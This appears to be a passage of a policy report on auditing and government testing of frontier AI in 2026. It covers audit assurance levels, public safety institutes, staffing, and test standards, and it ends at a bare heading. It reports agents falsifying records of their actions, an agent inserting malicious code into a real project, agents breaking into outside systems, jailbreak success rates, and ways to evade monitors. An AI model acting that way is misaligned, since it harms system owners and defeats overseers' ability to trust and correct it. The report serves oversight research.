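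The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Central bank governors set it up in 1974, although Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Committee's third set of rules, Basel III. The Committee cannot punish a bank. National regulators write its standards into their own rules and send examiners to check that banks follow them. Those regulators and central banks are the Committee's members, while commercial banks can only comment. An AI committee modeled on it would need national supervisors as members, but the United States has no agency that examines frontier developers the way bank examiners examine banks.

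Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay, recommends an international AI body modeled on the boards that govern global finance. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty, but a standards body could start without one.

Some governments could provide the missing enforcement by controlling access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. Australia announced its own version on November 10. Developers of frontier models would have to allow independent evaluation, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's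 *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a bill or said which companies the rules would cover.

Purely voluntary agreements are easier to reach but much weaker. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that promises some independent testing and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how the call would be enforced, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

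### What an auditor would examine

A standards body with legal force would still need people who can find out what happens inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for that work. Its auditors would rely on non-public information.

The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behavior that the developer did not intend, information security failures such as the theft of model weights, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

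Auditors would study the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. A developer runs many models at once, and the one it shows an auditor may be the safest. Engineers can also change the settings after the test, for example by giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together: a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps. And a company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

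Auditors need deep access to the models and to records of computing use, internal risk assessments and minutes of release decisions. Companies reasonably fear leaks. Brundage and colleagues propose methods that other industries already use, such as letting a few vetted people read secret documents on company premises. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

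### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit report know how far to trust it, since a three-week audit cannot justify as much confidence as a year-long one. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it would miss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
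| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews and some access to the model's internals | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
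| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as an early goal for the leading ones. They count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but they guessed that heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

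The main obstacle to the upper levels is proving that nothing has been left out of what the auditor sees. An employee can carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safeguard in a moment. To rule out such events, an auditor would need a trustworthy record of what all the company's chips had been running. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but these methods are still too slow for frontier models. The field also lacks detailed criteria that everyone accepts, so two competent auditors could judge the same safeguard differently. The paper deals mainly with closed models, and says that legal barriers and political rivalry would make it harder to extend audits to China.

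### One claim, from promise to published conclusion

The Accord companies have promised controls to stop models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters. Suppose a developer claims that it already has such a control and hires an auditor to check it at level 2.

The claim "We detect unauthorized actions" is too vague to test, so the company commits to a more exact one. Its monitoring software will flag at least 95% of attempts by its AI agents to reach outside computers without permission, and a member of staff will respond within an hour. When the auditor asks where this applies, the company lists its public product and three groups of research computers, and the contract covers them all. The auditor writes down the tests and the passing score before starting, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

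The auditor then stages 100 forbidden connections in the public product and 100 on the research computers, without telling the staff when. The software flags 98 in the product but only 71 on the research computers. The auditor learns from interviews that the research figure is lower because engineers in one research group had switched off the software, which slowed their experiments.

Next, the auditor searches a random week of network records for real incidents that nobody flagged. These records must come from equipment that the agents cannot alter. Trager reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they found a way to falsify the records of their actions.

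The company sees a draft and may correct errors of fact. It shows that it had permitted six of the connections counted as missed in research. The auditor checks the permission records and removes those six from the count, which raises the research score from 71% to 76%. The company also switches the software back on, and the software flags 96 of 100 new attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 90% and 98%, so the auditor can call the result consistent with the claim but not proof of it.

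The company's directors get the full report. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. It might read as follows:

- **Assurance:** level 2, moderate.
- **Public product:** results consistent with the claim.
- **Research computers:** the claim was false when the audit began. Results after repairs were consistent with it.
- **Limits:** the auditor relied on the company's list of research computers, and staged attempts may be easier to detect than those a model devises.
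- **Expiry:** the conclusion lapses if the company changes the software or gives its agents new tools.

A reader learns useful things from this, including that the company had been wrong about its own research division. But a level 2 audit would probably not have found a fourth research group if the company had left it off the list.

### Who pays and who chooses

The most common objection to private auditing is that the audited company pays for it. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms that depended on large clients missed or excused the frauds at Enron in the United States and Wirecard in Germany.

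Brundage and colleagues accept the objection and propose several protections. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audit. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Auditors would keep consulting work separate from audits and avoid relying on any one client.

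That last rule is hard to apply to such a small industry. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six Accord companies would exceed either limit even if they all paid the same, because each would supply about 17% of its fees. The auditor would need other clients, or the limit would have to be higher.

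A better solution is to stop the company from paying its auditor directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors. The paper requires payment from another source at level 3. There is little evidence on which method works best, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. The Accord companies are instead due to hire their own auditors by December 31.

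A company can also influence an audit by withholding documents or replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Standard contracts would make both harder. The audit report would have to list what the company refused to show, and if the company withheld something without good reason, the auditor would assume it was unfavorable. Public terms of engagement would make it easier to notice when a company replaced a critical auditor with a more lenient one. But these protections work only if the company has to accept the contract and publish the result, which is a strong argument for the audit duties in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act.

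Someone must also check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would do so under the Accord, though her company sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favored accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest an AI board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI board would set standards with government approval, repeat some audits to see whether it reached the same conclusions, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Many of its members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

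### Whether five companies need an audit industry

Few organizations can do deep audits of frontier AI developers today. METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, has 15 to 20, by the paper's estimates. Requiring deep audits of every developer at once would probably lead to rushed work. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire security testers, accountants, biologists and university researchers for the parts of an audit they know. This is plausible for information security, where the profession is mature, but less so for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, because most people with that skill work for the developers or the few existing evaluators.

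Khan objects to OpenAI's blueprint on the grounds that a government overseeing about five companies could inspect them itself, and the shortage strengthens that objection. Level 2 audits of all five would cost perhaps $5 million, or half of CAISI's 2026 budget.

Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire and keep such specialists and to adapt as models change. They also worry about concentrating power, since the same government may be a developer's regulator, customer and opponent in court. The concern about power is the stronger argument, given how the administration treated Anthropic in 2026. The argument about government capacity is less certain, because UK AISI has recruited such specialists, and the paper itself cites as a model for continuous monitoring the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and large banks, who in the United States work for federal agencies.

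The two approaches can also work together. According to the paper, level 4 would probably need government involvement, for access to secrets and for enforcement. A government could station its own inspectors at the few leading developers and have private auditors examine the rest. Each group could occasionally repeat the other's work.

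## Can governments check what companies tell them?

Governments could repeat an auditor's work only if they employed enough people able to do it. Some company claims are also much easier to check than others. If a developer says its model cannot break into a bank's payment system, a laboratory with the right access can test that claim. If the developer says it has reported every incident, or that it runs no stronger model internally, testing cannot settle the matter, and officials would need the power to search the company's records.

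Most governments have too few laboratories and powers to check what companies tell them. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were at the end of August 2026. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at testing models, verifying what companies do and holding anyone to account. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

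### Four public testing bodies

CAISI and UK AISI test models with the developers' consent. The European Commission's AI Office also evaluates models and can enforce the EU's AI Act. Germany's institute, AISI Deutschland, is the newest of the four. The German government decided on June 8, 2026, to create it, and it started work in Berlin at the end of August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

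| | CAISI (United States) | UK AISI | EU AI Office | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's number (July 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | European Commission staff | Borrowed from two existing agencies (August 2026) |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a federal loan | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Paid from the European Commission's budget | No long-term budget (October 2026); proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year |
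| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers (2026) | Voluntary agreements with the major developers (2026) | Can demand access under the AI Act | Talks with Anthropic, but no test of Mythos by October 2026 |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can enforce the AI Act | None |
| Freedom to report | No public evaluation reports since June 2026 | Publishes research and disclosed its own testing incident in August 2026 | Must protect trade secrets under the AI Act | Expected to share findings with business and civil society; details unsettled |

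ABC News puts the British institute's funding at eight times CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at six times CAISI's funding, after adding half of a $10 million federal loan that CAISI is receiving over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million. Congress has kept the allocation at $10 million for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

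The gap is about to grow. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reported that Britain's October budget included the extra £120 million for UK AISI, which the Treasury said would go toward developing standards. If the money were spread over three years, for example, it would raise the institute's yearly funding by about 60%. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists another £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

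UK AISI has achieved a lot with its funding. DSIT, the technology ministry that then housed the institute, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only a rough measure, since companies decide what to include and CAISI may have given them findings that they did not publish.

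But the British institute has no power to make a company strengthen a safeguard, delay a release or submit a model for another test (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). If it criticizes a developer too harshly, it may lose access to the next model. Companies can also report that a government tested a model without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought the repairs were good enough.

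Under the AI Act, the EU AI Office can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, a legal power the other three lack. A developer that refuses can be fined. The Office can therefore investigate a claim even when the company doesn't want it checked. It still needs specialists who can tell whether the documents are complete and the tests are sound.

Germany is an example of a country that started late. Its government at first had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, although German officials were worried about what the model could do to the country's banks. By late October, the federal cybersecurity agency had still not tested it, mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reported. That same month, the government told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the organization, staffing or funding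 of its AI security institute (Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)). Until that changes, Germany depends heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

### CAISI loses two directors and stops publishing

Besides its budget problems, CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the removal to his previous job at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the Pentagon and with David Sacks. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who runs NIST, CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director and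 was still doing both jobs in November.

The center also became less open. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model evaluations. Asia Society describes this as a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The White House declared the framework under that order complete in early August, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

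In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The officials would report to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November, ABC News, citing two former government officials, reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

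Critics see a loss of independence and fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass a company it favors, or play up findings about a company it dislikes. Others think that CAISI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made.

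This second view has some merit. CAISI had very little influence on the action against Anthropic in June, and its staff might have been heard if they had worked down the hall from the president's advisers. Kratsios also told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

More White House management seems unlikely to give CAISI more influence, because the center may already have had it. According to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around April. If they accepted, White House officials were already helping to manage the center during the months when it lost its second director, stopped publishing and had little say over Anthropic's models.

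Britain shows that a testing body can work close to the head of government and still publish. UK AISI moved into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In August, it promoted its "direct lines to No. 10" in a job advertisement. It also admitted that month that it had not been actively monitoring its agents when one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The case for the White House move would look much better if CAISI started publishing again, including findings awkward for the administration.

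### Expertise in one office, authority in another

Asia Society's analysts describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both the American and Chinese governments. The officials who know most about testing frontier models have little power over what happens to those models, while those who do have that power lack the specialists to evaluate them. In the United States, the relevant knowledge and powers are divided among at least six offices.

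| Office | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models | Any power over a release |
| NSA | Classified knowledge of cyber attack and defense; decides which models count as covered | A remit beyond security, and power to block a release |
| National Cyber Director | Coordination of network defense; a leading role in drafting the June order | Its own staff for testing frontier models |
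| Energy Department | Classified nuclear and radiological tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 | Any power over a release |
| Treasury | A secretary who is close to the president and leads the AI talks with China | More than a small staff for the subject |
| Commerce Department's export control office | Power to cut off foreign access to a model | A law designed for AI safety |

The action against Anthropic in June shows the gap in practice. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed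 the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Good test results might not have changed the decision, since officials also had commercial and diplomatic interests to weigh. But nobody had to explain why they were setting the technical evidence aside. A simple remedy would leave the decision with politicians but require any official who restricts or clears a model to get CAISI's written assessment first and explain any departure from it.

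Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has secure facilities and supercomputers. It has also shown that civilian and secret work can go together by developing a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with Anthropic and sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But a move would take time and would not in itself give CAISI any power over developers.

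The German debate has exposed a difficulty with giving one agency both expertise and enforcement powers. The Federal Network Agency, one of the two agencies that staff AISI Deutschland, also enforces the AI Act in Germany. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that developers may withhold secrets from the institute if the agency could use them to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

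Wählisch, by contrast, worries that without a formal route from a test result to an authority that can act, the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing. If its staff found that a particular model could shut down German hospitals, a regulator could do little with a general finding about "some frontier models".

Both arguments make sense as long as access is voluntary. A company that can refuse a test will prefer a tester who keeps the findings confidential. If the law requires access, the tester no longer needs to promise confidentiality to get it, though the company may still be less candid in conversation. Germany could also keep ordinary findings confidential and write an exception into the institute's law for dangers above an agreed level of severity. Developers would then know in advance what the institute would pass on.

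### An illustration: staff for 30 reviews a year

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly a small agency can run out of people.

Suppose one review of a frontier model takes 6 evaluators 20 working days, or 120 evaluator-days. If developers submit 30 new or heavily modified models a year, the reviews take 3,600 evaluator-days. If each evaluator has 200 days a year for this work, after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs 18 evaluators.

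Eighteen evaluators are enough only if the models arrive at even intervals. If developers release four in the same month, the agency needs 24. Over the whole year, those 24 people would spend about three-quarters of their time on reviews and the rest on research and improving the tests.

With benefits and overheads, an evaluator might cost $250,000 to $400,000 a year. At that price, CAISI's $10 million allocation would pay for 25 to 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Hiring 24 evaluators would leave $400,000 to $4 million for managers, security, computing and CAISI's other work, such as testing foreign models. That could be a serious constraint, because UK AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking skills and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*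 (2026). AI agents could do some of the evaluators' work, but they would add to the computing bill.

Suppose Congress gives the agency 30 days for each review and lets a developer release its model if the agency is late. The agency has 18 evaluators, enough for three teams, and four models arrive on the same day. The fourth model waits four weeks for a free team, gets about two days of testing and goes on sale. With a 30-day extension, which the American AI Security Act would allow, the agency could finish the fourth review on about day 56, before the extended deadline of day 60.

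The agency could instead divide its 18 people among all four models. Each review would then get 90 evaluator-days over the same four weeks, and all four models would go on sale with a quarter of the planned testing undone.

With the $20 million a year in the CAISI bill, this imaginary agency could employ 24 evaluators and still have at least $10 million for computing and other work. Obernolte had wanted $100 million, but according to Transformer a House rule prevented the committee from authorizing more than $20 million.

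### Better pay and faster hiring

Federal pay limits make it harder for agencies to hire people who can check AI companies' claims. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the 2025 pay ceiling at $195,200 for most federal employees and $250,600 for the most senior officials. The think tank, which supports President Trump's agenda, puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at more than $500,000. Agencies can add bonuses, but total pay generally cannot exceed $250,600.

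The Office of Personnel Management could raise the pay for some AI jobs above that ceiling under an existing power called critical position pay. Its director, Scott Kupor, is unusually well placed to do this because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The think tank also proposes that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on pay and recruitment, as the Pentagon already can. Twenty experts would be enough for the average workload in the illustration, but not for the month with four releases.

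The best evidence that special pay helps recruitment comes from UK AISI, which pays more than the rest of the civil service and has attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pralle and colleagues also credit the institute's access to computing, London location and research mandate, so it is unclear how much of its recruiting success is due to pay.

German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for the institute to be exempt. Pralle and colleagues would set it up as a company wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, a state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and it can carry over 30%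 of its yearly federal money into later years. SPRIND shows that such an arrangement is legally possible in Germany, but not that it would attract experts in testing AI. Pralle and colleagues stress that parliament would have to grant the institute these freedoms by law, because setting it up as a company would not be enough.

Money will not remove every obstacle to hiring. Experts who leave an AI company for the US government may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which can cost them far more than a cut in salary. Burns was removed after four days, in part because he had worked at a leading developer, and this probably discouraged others with the same background, who are the people CAISI most needs.

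### Secondments

Kratsios told the July hearing that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025, already works this way. It brings in 1,000 technologists at a time for one or two years and sends teams of 30 to 40 to most large agencies. One team with the right skills would more than cover the workload in the illustration.

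The program received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. That suggests many technologists will accept government pay for a short time, but it is unclear how many of them can test a frontier model. The agencies pay the salaries, so CAISI would need a larger budget to take a team. The institute suggests that Congress contribute $50 million to the program, which would cover a third of each salary.

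It also proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The agency would need 28 reservists to do the work of 18 full-time evaluators. Reservists would be most useful in months when several models arrived together, because the agency would not have to pay them for the rest of the year.

But many of the best candidates work for developers. An engineer might review a competitor's unreleased model and return to their own company a month later. The government could bar reservists from reviewing models made by their employer or its direct competitors, but that would exclude them from reviewing most frontier models. Borrowing people from universities, nonprofit organizations and federally funded research centers would create fewer conflicts of interest. An existing exchange program allows this and lets the government and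 the home institution share the cost.

### Testing shared with allies

The United States and Britain have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. If Britain took half of the 30 reviews in the illustration, the American agency would need 9 evaluators instead of 18. But two laboratories that examine the same model can catch each other's mistakes, and dividing the reviews would remove that check. The allies might sensibly divide the routine tests and both examine the few most dangerous models.

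An ally can share only what it is allowed to see. British scientists began evaluating the latest generation of models in October "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The wording suggests that the US government had some say over the scientists' access to the models. Pralle and colleagues also mention reports that UK AISI had trouble getting models before release. If the United States came to rely on British tests, it would have a good reason not to obstruct them.

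Cooperation is less immediately useful to Germany, which has few results to offer in return. A country in that position can at least bring together the experts it already has. Wählisch notes that France did this by linking four organizations that work on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without creating a new legal entity.

### Fees on developers

Charging developers fees could give a testing body funding that grows with its workload. If five developers shared the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs, each would pay $20 million. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's proposed law is spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, and $20 million would be less than 2% of that budget for a company above the threshold.

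Most experience with such fees comes from other industries. Drug companies, for example, help pay for reviews of their products. LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are putting up to £200 million into a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's share, which suggests that AI developers could afford to contribute. But they offered that money voluntarily, and a testing body that depended on donations would have to worry about offending its donors.

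A compulsory fee, set by law and collected by the tax authorities or the Treasury, would reduce that danger. The fee should not depend on whether a model passes. Charging for each review would give developers a reason to describe major changes as minor, so a yearly levy based on revenue or research spending would probably work better.

### Contracted evaluators

Governments can also hire outside evaluators for work that their own staff cannot do. The most relevant example is the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are run for the government by private contractors or universities. They have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. They already had the buildings, clearances and weapons scientists, which a new contractor would need years to assemble.

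Developers can limit what their outside evaluators see and can stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out in an article carried by ABC News. If the government is the client, a developer cannot dismiss an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, but it can still refuse access unless a law requires it to cooperate.

The testing incidents of summer 2026 showed that contractors also need supervision. An agency that contracts out its tests needs enough of its own experts to check how a contractor set up an experiment and to repeat part of the work when a result looks wrong.

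## Can monitoring standards be written with today's measurements?

An agency with enough experts to repeat a test still has to decide what result should worry it. That decision depends on whether the test is valid and reliable, two criteria that Kasirzadeh (2024) borrows from social science in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. A valid test accurately reflects the property in question, and a reliable one gives consistent results. A hacking test that a model can pass by looking up the answers is not valid, even if the score is the same every time. Some AI tests are now valid and reliable enough to support a rule, but tests for some of the gravest risks are not.

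### Seven things a standard must settle

The table lists what a usable standard must specify and fills in each item for one danger, an AI agent breaking into outside computer systems. Several models did this during tests in 2026. The provisions and numbers are only illustrative.

| Item | Sample provision |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model no more than twelve months behind the best that can work for an hour without supervision, including models that never leave the company |
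| Property measured | How often an agent tries to enter a computer outside boundaries that the testers wrote down beforehand, when nobody has told it to |
| Test conditions | 1,000 runs of long tasks in a sealed imitation of the internet; outside testers choose the tasks, keep them secret and check the full record of each run |
| Threshold | No more than one attempt in the 1,000 runs |
| Action | Above the threshold, the model loses internet access until it passes a new test. If it enters a real outside system, the company shuts it down the same day and tells the system's owner |
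| Who sees the result | The company's board and the testing agency get the full report within a week; the public gets a summary within a month |
| Revision | Every six months, and after any incident that the test should have predicted |

The number of runs matters as much as the number of attempts allowed. A model that makes only one attempt in 1,000 runs may have done so by chance, and its true rate could be nearly 0.5%. If testers did only 100 runs and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%.

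The sample standard defines its models by ability because a threshold in computing power goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The three state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If a model takes that many operations to train today, an equally capable model a year from now would take about 3 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of that range and less than 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast end.

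Monitoring standards can now build on an official American definition of the property they measure. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their central term, "SI control incident", means an agent has taken significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into attacking a bank, the agencies treat the attack as instructed.

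That distinction helps engineers, because a model that is easily tricked needs a different fix from one that exceeds its instructions. The bank is harmed either way, so a government would need a second standard for agents that attackers hijack. The word "significant" is also open to dispute, like the undefined terms in OpenAI's proposed law.

The same practices cover several other items on the list. Under them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should define the boundaries for each agent, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed outside them, prepare rules for shutting it down, and report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. But each operator draws its own boundaries, so two companies could count the same behavior differently.

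Test conditions involve a trade-off between realism and safety. A sealed test protects bystanders, but an agent may behave differently if it notices the internet is fake. UK AISI gave its agents internet access in the summer test that went wrong, because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It was ready to resume most testing by October 1.

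When a model fails a test, the developer can pause training or delay release rather than face a ban. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company has also paused training runs and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A public standard could require the same steps and prevent OpenAI from changing the pass mark on its own.

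### Which risks testers can measure

Hacking ability is the easiest to measure because an agent either gets into the target computer or fails. The main weakness is that thorough tests are expensive.

Testers can also measure how well a model's safeguards resist known attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a July test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. The attacks used requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field counted as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found 448 of these for Grok 4.5, where finding one cost about $58, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000 of searching.

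FAR.AI also published a minimal standard that defines the attacks a frontier model should withstand. A regulator could adopt something like it now, because some developers already defend against these attacks. FAR.AI calls the standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and passing it would show only that a model resists published techniques.

Biological danger is harder to measure because testers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus with a model's help. They rely on substitutes, such as exam questions and harmless laboratory work, and experts can disagree about how much these tests reveal. Some of the newest public scores measure safeguards instead. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. That chance is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini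 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. The scores do not measure whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon.

An agent's conduct over a long task can be observed, but not with a quick test. Anthropic argued in a November paper that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

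No test measures loss of control directly, so testers look at conditions that would make it more likely, such as monitoring systems failing to catch agents that break their rules. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked these conditions in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models and found many of them getting worse, some faster than expected. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more reassuring. In five of its cases, agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if it had been used.

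Neither set of findings gives a probability that people will lose control of AI. UK AISI thinks, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI until 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A standard could not use these expert judgments as a pass mark.

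Many figures describe how AI is speeding up its own development, but they share no common unit. UK AISI collected several in a November 30 letter to the prime minister, according to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI instead measures how much work agents do per researcher each day, which rose during the year from about half a working day to almost six working days. These figures don't show which company's research is speeding up more. Much of the data comes from the developers themselves, and a large volume of agent work does not show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

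### Why the final result is not enough

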